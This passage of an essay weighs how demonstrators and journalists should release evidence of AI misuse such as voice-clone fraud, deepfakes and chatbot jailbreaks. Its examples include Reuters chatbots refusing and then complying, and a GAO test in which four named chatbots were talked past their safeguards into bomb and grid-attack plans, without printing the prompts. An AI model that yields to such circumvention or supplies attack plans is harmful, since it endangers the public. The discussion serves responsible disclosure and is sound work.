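| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | +13% | +8% to +18% |
| A celebrity's suicide, with the method reported | Suicides by the same method | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| One more article about suicide of any kind | All suicides | +0.2% | −0.3% to +0.8% |

Such comparisons can't prove that the reports caused the deaths, and journals may have published mainly the studies that found an increase. Three of the celebrity studies concerned the same actor. When Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues kept only the best of those three, the increase fell from 13% to 10%. The near-zero result for general reporting is hard to interpret because it mixes harmful articles with helpful ones and covers only a few days.

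None of the combined studies sorted reports by whether they followed the guidelines. The results therefore support caution in reporting celebrity deaths, but they don't show how many lives each item of WHO's advice saves.

### Does publicity add harm or redirect it?

In 1991 an American book that recommended particular methods of suicide to terminally ill people became a best-seller. Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993) compared deaths in New York City before and after its publication. Deaths by one of the recommended methods rose substantially in the year after publication, but the overall suicide rate did not change significantly. The book seems to have influenced which method some people used without increasing the number of suicides.

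A national follow-up in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* (1994) found the same pattern. Deaths by one recommended method rose from 334 to 437 and by another from 3,143 to 3,314, while the national suicide total didn't change. But about 31,000 Americans a year died by suicide at the time, so even if the book had caused all 274 of the added deaths, the total would have risen by less than 1%. Chance alone can change a total of that size by a few hundred from one year to the next. The national figures are therefore consistent with the book having only changed which method people used, but they would look much the same if it had caused 200 extra deaths.

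The celebrity studies are evidence against redirection as a general rule, because the total number of suicides rose after a celebrity's suicide. If publicity only changed people's choice of method, the total would have stayed the same.

*Suicide epidemics* (Thomas, Chang and Gunnell, 2011) examined three periods in which a new suicide method became common, two in England and Wales and one in Taiwan. With men and women counted separately, overall suicide rates rose in five of the six groups, by 23% to 71%. Among men in England and Wales, deaths by other methods fell slightly, which suggests that some people switched, but the fall offset only about an eighth of the new deaths in the first period and a quarter in the second. Other things besides publicity also changed in these periods, and Taiwan's suicide rate had been rising for years before the new method appeared.

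Reports may also influence people without teaching them anything new. Cheng, Chen and Yip (2017), in *Media effects on suicide methods*, studied four Hong Kong newspapers from 1998 to 2005. News of a suicide tended to precede more deaths by the same kind of method, mostly within a day or two. This was as true of long-familiar methods as of a new one. People already knew about the familiar methods, so any effect of those reports must have come from drawing attention to the methods or making them seem more acceptable.

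But the size of that effect is hard to believe. Cheng and colleagues estimated that there was one additional death for about every two articles. Across the 6,308 articles they collected, that would mean coverage in four newspapers caused nearly half of all suicides in Hong Kong over those years. It is more likely that some of the same pressures increased both deaths and coverage.

Coverage doesn't always spread a new method. A study of Taiwanese newspapers describes about a week of extensive reports on two deaths in 1994, but the method did not spread then. It spread only several years later, when the number of reports grew, although none appeared on the front pages of the papers reviewed.

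### How far does this apply to fraud?

Redirection is quite plausible for organised fraud. Seeing a film doesn't let a gang with ten callers make many more calls, so the gang may use the film's idea in place of an old one. But redirection can do a lot of damage if the new method works better. If the gang makes 1,000 calls a month and deceives 10 people with a human actor, switching to a cloned voice that deceives 20 would double the number of victims without any new fraudsters or extra calls.

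A change of method can also catch victims unprepared. Families who have learned to distrust a stranger asking for money may still trust a familiar voice. Over time they can learn to distrust that too, and an old method may then work better for the gang. A rise in cloned-voice calls may therefore be partly a change in how criminals work rather than a rise in crime. A demonstrator who wants to know whether publicity caused harm should count total losses as well as reports of the new fraud.

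The numbers from suicide research don't apply to fraud reports. A vulnerable reader in distress differs greatly from someone deciding whether a crime is worth committing, and the 13% and 30% figures are for reports about famous people whom readers may have admired. Few people will identify with the anonymous caller in a consumer warning. Potential victims can also use the details in a fraud report to protect themselves, a benefit that a report of a suicide method lacks.

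The points about prominence and repetition probably do apply to demonstrations of AI misuse, as does the warning about unusual methods. WHO's preference for stories of people who coped also suggests a better film, in which Anna's father becomes suspicious, hangs up and rings her. Studies of such stories about suicide found small reductions in suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people. That doesn't mean the same format would deter a fraudster, but it would at least show families what to do.

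### Reporting before the tipping point

Some stories give an obscure person or idea an audience. *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), a report by the media scholar Whitney Phillips, examines this problem through interviews with dozens of journalists about their coverage of extremists and online trolls. These groups often wanted hostile coverage because it spread their slogans to people who would never have visited their forums.

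Phillips suggested that journalists consider whether a story has reached a tipping point, meaning that it has spread beyond the community where it began. Before that point, an article that condemns a hoax may make it famous. Afterwards, journalists can no longer contain the hoax by staying silent, and a good article can correct it. Press coverage of DeepNude, which overwhelmed the app's server with new users, seems to have come too early.

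But the women whose photographs people were feeding into DeepNude were already at risk. Without the coverage, they would not have been warned, and the app might have stayed on sale. The number of people talking about something is a poor measure of the tipping point when the victims don't know what is happening to them.

Fraud makes that problem worse because fraudsters avoid publicity, unlike trolls, who gain from it. A telephone fraudster loses when families read about the latest trick, so a scam can spread to thousands of homes without becoming a public topic. For fraud, it makes more sense to ask whether the scam has harmed people outside the group that invented it. By that measure, voice cloning passed the tipping point long ago, and a warning about it mainly informs people who are already in danger.

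The amplification argument is much stronger for people who sell criminal tools or spread propaganda, because they need customers or readers. A journalist can often warn about what they do without helping them find either. For example, a journalist can describe an app that makes fake nudes, explain how victims can get images removed, and press payment companies to stop serving the seller, all without naming the app.

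When a harm hasn't yet spread, journalists can also tell a smaller audience first. A trade magazine for bank security staff could report a new way to get past voice checks months before a national newspaper does. Some criminals read trade magazines, but a newspaper would reach far more people who had never thought of the fraud.

### Putting public facts together

A journalist who checks each detail separately can miss the danger of the whole article. The American government made roughly this argument in March 1979, when it asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, from publishing an article that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, the freelance journalist who wrote it, had little scientific training. He had worked from published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants, and wanted to show that official secrecy about the bomb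 was largely an illusion.

The government replied that some of the ideas had never appeared together in public, and that the law on atomic secrets covered them wherever Morland had found them. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication while the case continued. He feared the article might help a country get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he didn't think it would let someone build one at home. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court decided whether the government could suppress a collection of public facts.

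The government was right that putting facts together can add to the danger. Public sources contain mistakes and irrelevant material, and Morland had spent months working out which statements were true and how they fitted together. A reader of the finished article could skip that work. But this probably helped very few people build a hydrogen bomb. Any country able to build one would have physicists who could do what Morland did, and everyone else would lack the materials. The lawsuit may have helped more than the article did, because it publicly confirmed that Morland was close to the truth.

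Many more people could use a well-organized account of a telephone fraud than could use details scattered across several articles. One newspaper may have named a suitable product, another quoted a story that persuades victims, and a third explained how gangs move the money. A long feature that combines these details could serve as a manual, even though every fact in it was already in print. The editor therefore needs to read the whole article as a beginner with bad intentions would, and look for the point where it gives that reader a plan.

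AI assistants make such an article less valuable because they can gather public facts in minutes. But an assistant may refuse or make mistakes, and newspaper reporters have usually checked what they print.

### Names, prompts and output

When journalists cover AI misuse, much of the decision is whether to name the tool, print the prompts and show what the AI produced.

Naming a legitimate company's product puts pressure on the company, as Consumer Reports' list did, but naming a tool made for abuse mostly advertises it. Journalists can give that name to police and researchers privately. The WHO similarly asks journalists not to publish a drug's brand name when reporting a suicide. Linking to either kind of product is harder to defend than naming it, because a link takes readers straight to the product and may raise the site's position in search results. Readers who want to check the story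 can learn as much from a description of the evidence.

A prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards is close to what Ofcom calls an essential detail, and it is unusually easy to use because a reader only has to copy it. Reuters could have reported that the chatbots refused at first and then complied, without printing its exact requests. If a company denies such a story, an independent expert can read the full conversation and say publicly whether it supports the reporting.

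The AI's output is often what the audience most needs to see or hear. Few people will believe that a cloned voice could fool them until they have heard one. A short extract is usually enough to convince them, and it gives a fraudster less to reuse than a complete email or phone call. A story about fake nudes doesn't need an example, and printing one would repeat the abuse.

Journalists also have to expect people to copy the output without the article. BuzzFeed's deepfake of Barack Obama revealed the impersonator only partway through, so anyone who kept just the opening had a convincing fake with no explanation. A label on the screen throughout would have been harder to remove, though it would have spoiled the surprise.

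## Do demonstrations improve defences and decisions?

A demonstrator who accepts some risk of helping fraudsters is counting on others to act on the warning. Companies can often do the most, because one change to a product protects all its users. Private reports led Google to retrain Gemini and the makers of DNA screening software to improve their products.

Public criticism has achieved less against voice fraud. Speechify's safeguards were still weak more than a year after Consumer Reports criticised them, and cloned voices could still pass banks' identity checks long after Joseph Cox's test. A private report to Speechify would hardly have done better, since the company already knew how little it checked and lacked a reason to pay for better checks.

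These are only a few cases, and the other companies that Consumer Reports criticised may have improved. Margaret Hassan also drew on its findings in her letters to the sellers, and a company may find a member of Congress harder to ignore than a consumer group.

Even a real fix may not last. The old weakness may return when a company replaces a chatbot's model, and somebody has to repeat the test to find out. A demonstrator could plan a second test from the start, which would take little extra work and give the company a reason to keep the fix.

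### What lawmakers do after a demonstration

CivAI, whose website lets visitors make deepfakes of themselves, keeps its strongest material for officials and other organisations. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes a session for legislative staff in Sacramento in May 2025. California State Assembly member Josh Lowenthal had let CivAI clone his voice and face. He called the clones "strikingly accurate" and the presentation a "wake-up call for policymakers". Michael Moore, who is in charge of information security for Arizona's secretary of state, gave CivAI's demonstration to election officials from the state's 15 counties. He said many more people now told him they really understood the danger.

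According to *Demos of AI-Powered Cybersecurity Threats*, CivAI keeps these demonstrations private to prevent misuse, but approved organisations can ask to see them. That caution makes sense because the software is close to a working tool. The Hermiston Herald's *Cybersecurity group put me through shocking cyberattack demo* (2024) describes a session in which the software used a link to reporter Ian Krietzberg's LinkedIn profile to write a personalised phishing email in 30 seconds. CivAI had built it by putting publicly available models behind a single interface, without training any of its own. A fraudster could do the same, but releasing the software would save them the work. Officials lose nothing by seeing the demonstration without getting a copy of the software.

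Krietzberg had been writing about AI for months and learned no new facts from the session, but it still shook him. His account is decent evidence that people feel differently about a familiar risk once they see it aimed at themselves. It is much less clear whether officials then make different decisions. Pluribus News names no law that came out of CivAI's briefings, and the group's founders told it that they don't pitch specific policies. So far, the evidence that the briefings succeed is mostly the officials' own praise.

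Georgia legislator Brad Thomas, who wanted to ban deepfakes in politics, came closer to a measurable result. He played his colleagues a fake recording of two opponents endorsing his bill, and the committee then passed it 8 to 1, according to GZERO Media's *Deepfake recordings make a point in Georgia*. But nobody had counted the votes beforehand, and the bill might have passed easily without the recording. In Connecticut, staff cloned the voice of Senator Tony Hwang (2024) and published the result to support his testimony on AI legislation.

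States were passing laws against political deepfakes anyway, and Montana became the 25th to do so in the same month as the Sacramento session. Real incidents, such as the fake Biden robocall of January 2024, gave legislators a reason to act without any demonstration. Most of these laws only require political actors to disclose their use of AI, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), and foreign propagandists are unlikely to comply.

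A frightening message can also push opinion too far. In an American experiment, people who read an article that focused only on the dangers of disinformation became slightly more willing to support heavily restrictive regulation. An article that also explained the limits of those dangers didn't have this effect. The participants were ordinary citizens, so lawmakers may react differently. CivAI could find out by giving half of the offices it visits a live demonstration and the other half a written briefing with the same facts, then comparing what each group knows and does six months later.

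### Can the public learn to resist?

The best evidence on whether warnings change behaviour comes from research on phishing emails at work. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied how 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health responded to simulated phishing emails over eight months. Employees who clicked on a link saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message.

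On average, about 13.8% of the control group clicked on each of the ten emails, compared with about 12% of the trained groups. The choice of email mattered far more, with fewer than 2% of employees clicking on one about an Outlook password and 31% on one about holiday policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of the users completed the training. Those who finished an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email, but this may be because careful people are more likely to finish. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found no significant effect from training in a similar trial with 12,511 people at an American financial technology company.

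Some of the small benefit may come from being reminded of the danger. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which emails that only threatened consequences for clicking again worked as well as training. But reminders wear off. In the studies Ho and colleagues review, people's scores on security quizzes fell back to their old level within one to five months.

These results are discouraging for a film that most people will watch once. Suppose the film about Anna's father worked as well as the hospital training and cut its viewers' losses by an eighth. In the earlier invented example, the film adds 300,000 dollars of harm, and families who don't know its advice lose 10 million dollars a year. If the film reaches a fifth of them, it prevents less harm than it adds:

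Prevented harm = 10 million dollars × 0.2 × 0.125 = 250,000 dollars

The film might do better than that, because ringing back on a known number is a single rule, whereas an employee has to judge dozens of emails a day.

Teaching people to recognise a cloned voice looks less promising. In a 2023 study described in Nautilus' *Is That Really Your Boss on the Phone*, fake voices fooled 529 listeners about 27% of the time, even though the listeners knew some were fake. Hearing examples first helped only a little. Neuroscience News' *Deepfake Detection* reports that brief training changed how 30 listeners' brains responded to AI voices, though the listeners could not yet reliably tell them apart from human ones. *AI Voice Phishing Performs on Par with Human Scammers*, a survey experiment with 4,100 American adults, found that frequent users of AI were no better at identifying AI voices than people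 who had never used it.

Some messages do make people more suspicious. *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in MINDSET* describes two experiments, each with 150 people, on voices with Scottish accents and dialects. When the researchers told listeners that AI could now produce such voices convincingly, they called fewer of the voices human. A bare warning about the risk of deception had no measurable effect. This gives some support to demonstrations, which show people what the technology can do. But calling fewer voices human is an improvement only when the voices are artificial.

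Listeners have become worse at recognising when a voice is real. ValidSoft's *AI Voices Are Getting Better* (2026) describes a study by Nicolas Müller and Wei Herng Choong of the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, who tested 1,768 people and compared the results with those of 2021. Accuracy on fake voices had barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real ones had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. The fall may be due to publicity about fakes, or to fakes improving so much that a natural-sounding voice is no longer good evidence of a human speaker.

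Advice to ring back avoids the problem because nobody has to judge the voice. If Anna's father always rings back, he can misjudge every voice and still keep his money, and he loses only two minutes when the caller really is Anna. A father who has learned only to be suspicious might hang up on her when she needs help. But the voice experiments tested whether people could identify speakers, so they can't show how many frightened parents would remember to ring back.

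### The cost in trust

Demonstrations of fake video may also make people doubt what is real. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Chadwick describes an experiment he published with Cristian Vaccari in 2020. Each of 2,005 British adults watched one of three versions of the BuzzFeed video of Barack Obama. Two of the versions were short clips that left out the part revealing that an actor was speaking. They then asked the viewers whether Obama had ever insulted Donald Trump in the words used in the video.

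| Version | Answered yes | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 4-second clip | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26-second clip | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video with the explanation | 16.9% | 27.5% |

The clips cut from BuzzFeed's video deceived no more people than the full video did, but they left more people unsure, and unsure viewers had less trust in news on social media. This is mildly favourable to BuzzFeed, which made the full video as a warning. But no group watched an unrelated video, so the experiment can't show whether the warning itself raised or lowered trust. Some viewers may also have answered "don't know" because they were thinking of what Obama might say in private.

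A warning can do far more harm when it circulates without its explanation. Vaccari and Chadwick describe a Pakistani film made to alert parents to child abduction, which ended with an actor holding up a sign that explained the message. In 2018 someone cut the ending, and the rest spread across India on WhatsApp as footage of a real kidnapping. In the panic that followed, mobs killed at least nine innocent people.

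Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested warnings about deepfakes in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. In their first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched either a real recording of an actor playing a politician or a deepfake of it. About half saw a warning above the video that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. The warning made viewers more suspicious but no more accurate. On a seven-point scale, it raised belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points among people watching the deepfake and by 0.73 points among people watching the real one.

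In the second experiment, 1,925 people watched genuine footage from 2002 of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising to protect abortion rights. The warning raised the share who thought the video was fake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also made people 14 percentage points less likely to accept the true claim that Romney had once supported access to abortion.

Ternovski and colleagues caution that they tested only an alarmist message, which people read immediately before watching. The effect might fade within days. Other kinds of information may work better. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that both written information and interactive games improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. The improvement may come from practice or from being told what to look for, but advice about visible flaws will go out of date as the flaws disappear.

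Politicians can exploit this doubt. The liar's dividend is the advantage a liar gains when people who know about fakes dismiss real evidence as fake. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) discusses the main earlier measurements of it, five experiments by Schiff and colleagues with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal, and some then read a false claim from the politician that the story was misinformation. The lie won the politician more support than an apology or silence when participants had read about the scandal, but it mostly failed when they had seen it on video.

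Grohmann and colleagues got a different result for video. They showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring their words, followed by either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 after lying but about 3 after apologising. An apology confirms the drunkenness, though, so part of the gap may be because confessing lowered the ratings, not because lying raised them. A third group that read no response would have separated the two effects. Most participants were also students, with no stake in either politician's career.

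Falsely calling a real recording a deepfake doesn't always work outside the laboratory. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines the case of Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician who announced in 2023 that his opponents had used AI to fake a recording of him. Many people who replied didn't believe him, and some told him he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake.

The experiments on the liar's dividend measure how much liars gain by calling real evidence fake when their audience has already heard of deepfakes. They don't show that any particular demonstration increased that gain. Researchers could test this by showing the BuzzFeed video to half of the participants a week before they learn of the scandal.

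### Who gains from a frightening demonstration?

An alarming result brings a demonstrator attention and probably donations or research funding. CivAI's *Press* page lists nearly 60 media appearances and mentions between January and November 2026, many about subjects far from its demonstrations. In August 2026, the group argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for policies to limit the risks of powerful AI models that anyone can download. This advocacy is legitimate, but a group that wants new rules has a reason to show officials its most alarming example instead of a typical one.

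Companies that sell defences have a similar interest. Proofpoint, which sells the training platform used in the hospital trial, responded to the poor results by calling them predictable and advising organisations on how to improve their training. ValidSoft, which publicised the finding that people had become worse at recognising real voices, sells voice-verification technology. The finding could still be correct, but ValidSoft would have had little reason to publicise the opposite result.

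People can also exaggerate after the experiment is over. Chadwick advised readers to ignore a newspaper's headline on an article about his own study. Good Authority's headline, *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, goes well beyond the experiment, which measured trust only in news on social media. In Georgia, Thomas played his colleagues only the fake that he said had cost about 50 dollars, but he told them that with a 1,000-dollar version "your own mother wouldn't be able to tell the difference".

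Ternovski and colleagues searched five popular American news sites in 2021 and found that 62.5% of the articles mentioning deepfakes used words such as "threat" or "danger". These warnings went beyond what the experimental evidence of the time supported. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes experiments with 5,724 Americans that found little sign that deepfakes were uniquely good at fooling voters. Those experiments are a poor guide to today's deepfakes, because the technology has improved enormously since then.

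Demonstrators can answer that people ignore a known risk until they see it for themselves. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of CivAI, told Krietzberg that policymakers had heard about AI fraud "a bajillion times" but that it "hits qualitatively differently" when the demonstration is personal and interactive. Krietzberg's reaction supports this. A legislator who has known the facts for years without acting may well need a shock more than another report.

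*Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on AI and elections, cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. Yet nearly 46% of British adults did not know that voice cloning scams exist, according to a Starling Bank survey cited in Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud*. A short notice that describes the scam and tells people to ring back would inform them without frightening them further.

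Hansen's argument also supports private briefings more than publication. The effect he describes depends on people seeing their own face or hearing their own voice, which they can't do in a film about somebody else's father.

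## How should a demonstrator decide what to release?

Security researchers, biologists and journalists have each worked out ways to handle dangerous information. They differ most in whom they tell first and whether the details ever become public.

| | Security research | Biosecurity | Journalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears first | The company that can fix the flaw | Funders and reviewers, ideally before the work starts | The editor, and anyone the reporter asks for comment |
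| What stays back | The details, for a while | Methods and data that would help make a weapon | Details a criminal would need |
| Who decides | The finder | The scientists, their funder and the journal | The editor |
| When the details come out | After a fix or a deadline | When the danger has passed, or sooner for vetted readers | Usually never |
| Assumption that fails for AI | One fix protects everybody | Few people have the skill and materials | Readers can't easily fill the gaps |

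None of these assumptions fails completely, but the journalists' assumption has probably weakened fastest. When an editor left out one step of a fraud, many dishonest readers used to get stuck, but now they can ask an AI assistant for the missing step.

### Guidance written for AI researchers

In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) made an early attempt to adapt other fields' practices to AI. They wrote for researchers whose software generates or alters images, audio, video and text, and treated release as a set of choices about what to share, when and with whom. They wanted major conferences to hold regular workshops on the subject, and institutions to take over the release practices that individual researchers would find burdensome and get wrong, much as IBBIS now does for the DNA screening data. But they deliberately didn't argue for any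 specific rule about when or how to release anything.

*Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits, made six recommendations. Researchers should write about the possible consequences of their work and make such discussion normal. Their managers should review those consequences early and commend people who spot problems. Conferences and journals should consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

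Conferences have adopted some of this. In 2025, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to state on a checklist whether they had described safeguards for any data or models with a high risk of misuse. The organisers accepted that effective safeguards are hard to provide and asked for a best effort. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, required authors to discuss the ethics of their work, but also expected them to share their code and data or justify withholding them.

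The most detailed recent scheme is for research on AI systems that deceive people. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes four risk levels modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. It rates each project on five scales, including how severe the harm could be, whether it could be undone and how many people it could affect. The worst score sets the level, so one serious danger is enough to place a project in a high level even if its other scores are low. Publication guidelines start at the second level. From the third, a team must also develop ways to detect or reduce the deception it creates, and at the fourth it faces outside security audits and limits on what it may publish. The researchers' good intentions don't lower the level, which seems right, because a misuser can copy a well-meant program as easily as any other.

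This guidance may still leave a demonstrator unsure whether to play the recording. It concerns research papers and models, so it offers little help to a campaigner with a film, and a single risk level for a whole project doesn't separate the harmless parts from the dangerous ones. The guidance also doesn't explain what to do when a reviewer and a demonstrator disagree. Journalists have even less guidance. In an article on AI news that also discusses Ovadya and Whittlestone's paper, Columbia Journalism Review suggested that journalists might sometimes delay a story or link sparingly.

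### A procedure

The following steps combine this guidance with the habits of the other fields.

1. Name the audience and the decision it should change. "Raising awareness" is too vague, because no amount of material is ever clearly enough.
2. Find the least detail that would change that decision. The demonstrator can show two or three members of the audience a bare claim, then add material until they would act, and stop there.
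3. Divide the material into components. For each one, ask how it could help a misuser (by teaching, supplying a tool, suggesting an idea, proving that it works, attracting attention or making the act seem normal), who would have it anyway, and how bad the result could be. The worst answer should count, not the average. Then read the components together, because harmless pieces can add up to a plan.
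4. Tell those who can fix the problem first, and give them a date. If nobody can fix it, start with whoever can protect the likely victims.
5. Choose an audience for each component. Some can go to everyone and some only to vetted people, and a few are better deleted.
6. Where readers need grounds for belief but not the details, let an outside expert examine the full record, or publish a hash commitment to it.
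7. Get a review from someone who gains nothing either way, once before the work starts and again before release.
8. Watch what happens afterwards, and settle in advance what would count as a reason to change course.

Most demonstrators will be tempted to skip the second step. They have usually spent months on the method and find it the most interesting part, while the audience may need only the result.

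### Why not decide alone?

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg open their paper on the unilateralist's curse with an example in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them want to keep it secret, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

The unilateralist's curse can affect even careful teams. Suppose five teams independently make the same discovery, and publishing it would do one unit of net harm. Each team honestly estimates the effect, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. Each then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good, so there is a 58% chance that at least one will publish.

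If the teams compared notes and followed the majority, they would make that mistake only about 3% of the time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position give weight to what the whole group would decide instead of acting only on their own judgement.

The 3% figure assumes that the teams' errors are independent. Five teams that have read the same papers and want the same publicity may all be too optimistic, in which case a vote helps much less. This is a good reason to find a reviewer outside the field.

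Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If publishing would do one unit of net good and any of five equally fallible reviewers can block it, at least one will do so 58% of the time. The problem is worse when reviewers are blamed for bad outcomes but get no credit for good ones. For most demonstrations, it makes more sense to ask several people and follow the majority.

If a finding was easy to make and nobody has published it, teams the demonstrator doesn't know about may have found it and chosen not to publish it. The demonstrator therefore has reason to ask around before assuming that nobody else has noticed it.

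### Working through an example

Suppose a university team builds a program that phones people in a relative's cloned voice and responds in real time. The team tests it on 180 parents who have agreed to take part in a study of phone calls. Their relatives have given permission, and no real payments are made. An actor posing as the relative gets 9 of 60 parents to agree to send money. The cloned voice persuades 24 of another 60. It persuades 6 of the remaining 60, whose families had promised a week earlier to call back on a known number.

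The team wants banks to hold large, unusual transfers for two hours so that customers have time to ring their relatives. It shows drafts to fraud managers at three banks. The managers already know that criminals clone voices, so the bare claim doesn't interest them. The results convince two of them, the third is convinced after hearing a few seconds of a call, and none of them asks for the code.

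| Component | How it could help a misuser | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Results for all three groups | Proves that the fraud works | Everyone |
| Ten seconds of one call | Suggests an opening line | Everyone, with a spoken label |
| Estimated profit per call | Proves that it pays | Bank staff |
| Which stories worked best | Teaches the hardest part | Bank staff, in person |
| Name of the cloning product | Attracts attention to a lax seller | The seller, then everyone after 90 days |
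| Way past the product's consent check | Teaches | The seller only |
| List of parts and settings | Teaches | Vetted researchers |
| Code | Supplies the tool | Nobody, though a reviewer can watch it run |

The results carry some risk because a fraudster learns that the clone more than doubled the actor's success. But families learn from the same table that ringing back cuts the clone's success by three-quarters, and it would be hard to publish one finding without the other. The team names the product after 90 days whether or not the seller has improved it, because customers should know if the problem remains, and a seller that has fixed it can say so.

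The team can test how much the list of parts would help a fraudster. It can ask six programmers who have never built such a system to write a plan for one, without building it or calling anybody. All six may use the web and an AI assistant. Two of them also get the draft public report, and another two get both the draft and the list. If the pair with neither document takes 10 hours, the pair with the report takes 9, and the pair with both takes 3, then the report saves a fraudster very little time and the list saves a lot. Six people can't give a precise estimate, but a gap that large would be hard to miss. This test measures demonstration uplift directly, which hardly anyone has tried to do. The team should repeat it every six months or so, because once outsiders can write the plan in three hours without the list, there is little reason to withhold it.

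The outside reviewer, a retired fraud investigator, notices that the press release includes the profit per call, which the team had meant to share only with banks. The team removes the figure because, together with the product's name and the recording, it would give a beginner most of a business plan.

Before release, the team puts an odd invented surname into the ten-second extract. If a victim later reports a caller who used that name, the police will have evidence, which they almost never get, that an offender copied a demonstration.

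### The US government's chatbot test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates the government's work for Congress, faced these choices with a much more dangerous subject. In spring 2026, its staff secretly tested whether Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini would help plan a terrorist attack. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), two chatbots gave information for building a bomb meant to kill many people and the other two planned attacks on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. All four had some safeguards, such as refusing requests or suspending the account, but the testers got around them with common techniques.

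GAO finished the report in October and released it on 18 November. It labels the chatbots Platforms A to D without revealing which is which. A table gives the type of attack, the type of target and whether the chatbot suggested a date. GAO redacted Platform B's timeline and altered Platform C's image of an attack. It also left out the prompts and the "recipes" for safety reasons. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) describes an interview in which GAO's Kevin Walsh explained those reasons.

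GAO was clearly right to leave out the prompts and recipes, since Congress doesn't need them to decide whether AI companies should face stricter rules. Its use of letters instead of platform names is harder to judge. The letters protect the companies from the pressure that named products face, but matching each name to a plan would tell a terrorist which chatbot to try for which attack. Names would also have encouraged readers to rank the platforms on weak evidence. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO assigned the scenarios at random and ran the test once on each platform, so a difference between two platforms could easily be luck.

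GAO could have withheld more. ABC News was able to repeat one plan's advice on how to buy supplies without attracting police attention, which helps an attacker but not a legislator. The altered image is probably harmless, but GAO could instead have written that the chatbot had drawn it.

More detail about the design would have been safe and useful. FedScoop reports that one company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and classed about a third of the responses as refusals, a third as harmless answers and the rest as attempts to steer the user towards something less harmful. GAO could have published figures like these for every platform, along with how often each suspended an account and how soon the tester returned. They would show how hard the safeguards were to get around without explaining how to do it.

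The test also can't show how much the chatbots added. GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" but says the chatbots produced plans in hours instead of weeks or months. GAO doesn't describe a comparison team that used only a search engine, so the "weeks or months" figure appears to be an estimate. GAO did check the plans carefully, through research, site visits and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that the visits revealed mistakes. One plan had roads in the wrong place, and high walls would have made the targets in another hard to see.

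GAO was right not to tell the companies about the tests beforehand, because they might have watched the test accounts more closely than other users' accounts. It did discuss the findings with them before publication, and ABC News says it shared results with companies that asked. Even so, Anthropic wrote that it couldn't verify the findings, though it accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. Google pointed out that the tests had used earlier models, and all four companies said their products had improved since.

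GAO could have answered most of these comments without publishing more detail about the attacks. It could have sent each company the complete record of the test of its model as soon as testing ended, without waiting for a request, and let an independent laboratory compare the records with the report. It could also have rerun the prompts on the newest models before publication and reported only how many still worked.

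Senator Maggie Hassan, who had asked for the report, announced that one of her first hearings as chair of the Senate's homeland security committee will be about the risks of AI. GAO therefore reached its intended audience, though Hassan needed little persuading. She said a terrorist could "in less than 12 hours walk away with a concrete playbook". GAO had been more careful, noting that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

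The report itself probably gave terrorists little help. It confirms that all four chatbots' safeguards can fail, which might encourage someone who had assumed the chatbots would refuse. But ABC News notes that authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada had already used AI to plan mass shootings, so the idea of using AI this way was already in the news.

### Objections to holding details back

Scientists object that nobody can replicate a study whose methods are secret. This is a serious problem, because mistakes often come to light only when someone else goes through the data. But exact replication is often impossible for AI anyway, because companies replace their models and the same prompts produce something different a year later. Other researchers can still repeat the design if they know how many people took part, what each group did, how many attempts failed and who judged the results.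 A second team that gets similar results with its own prompts provides better evidence than one that reuses the first team's, because it shows that the finding doesn't depend on the first team's wording.

At least one outsider has to see the raw records and redo the analysis to check whether the first team reported its results honestly. Replication won't reveal this. A hash commitment isn't enough either, because it shows only that the records haven't changed since they were hashed, and they can be wrong from the start.

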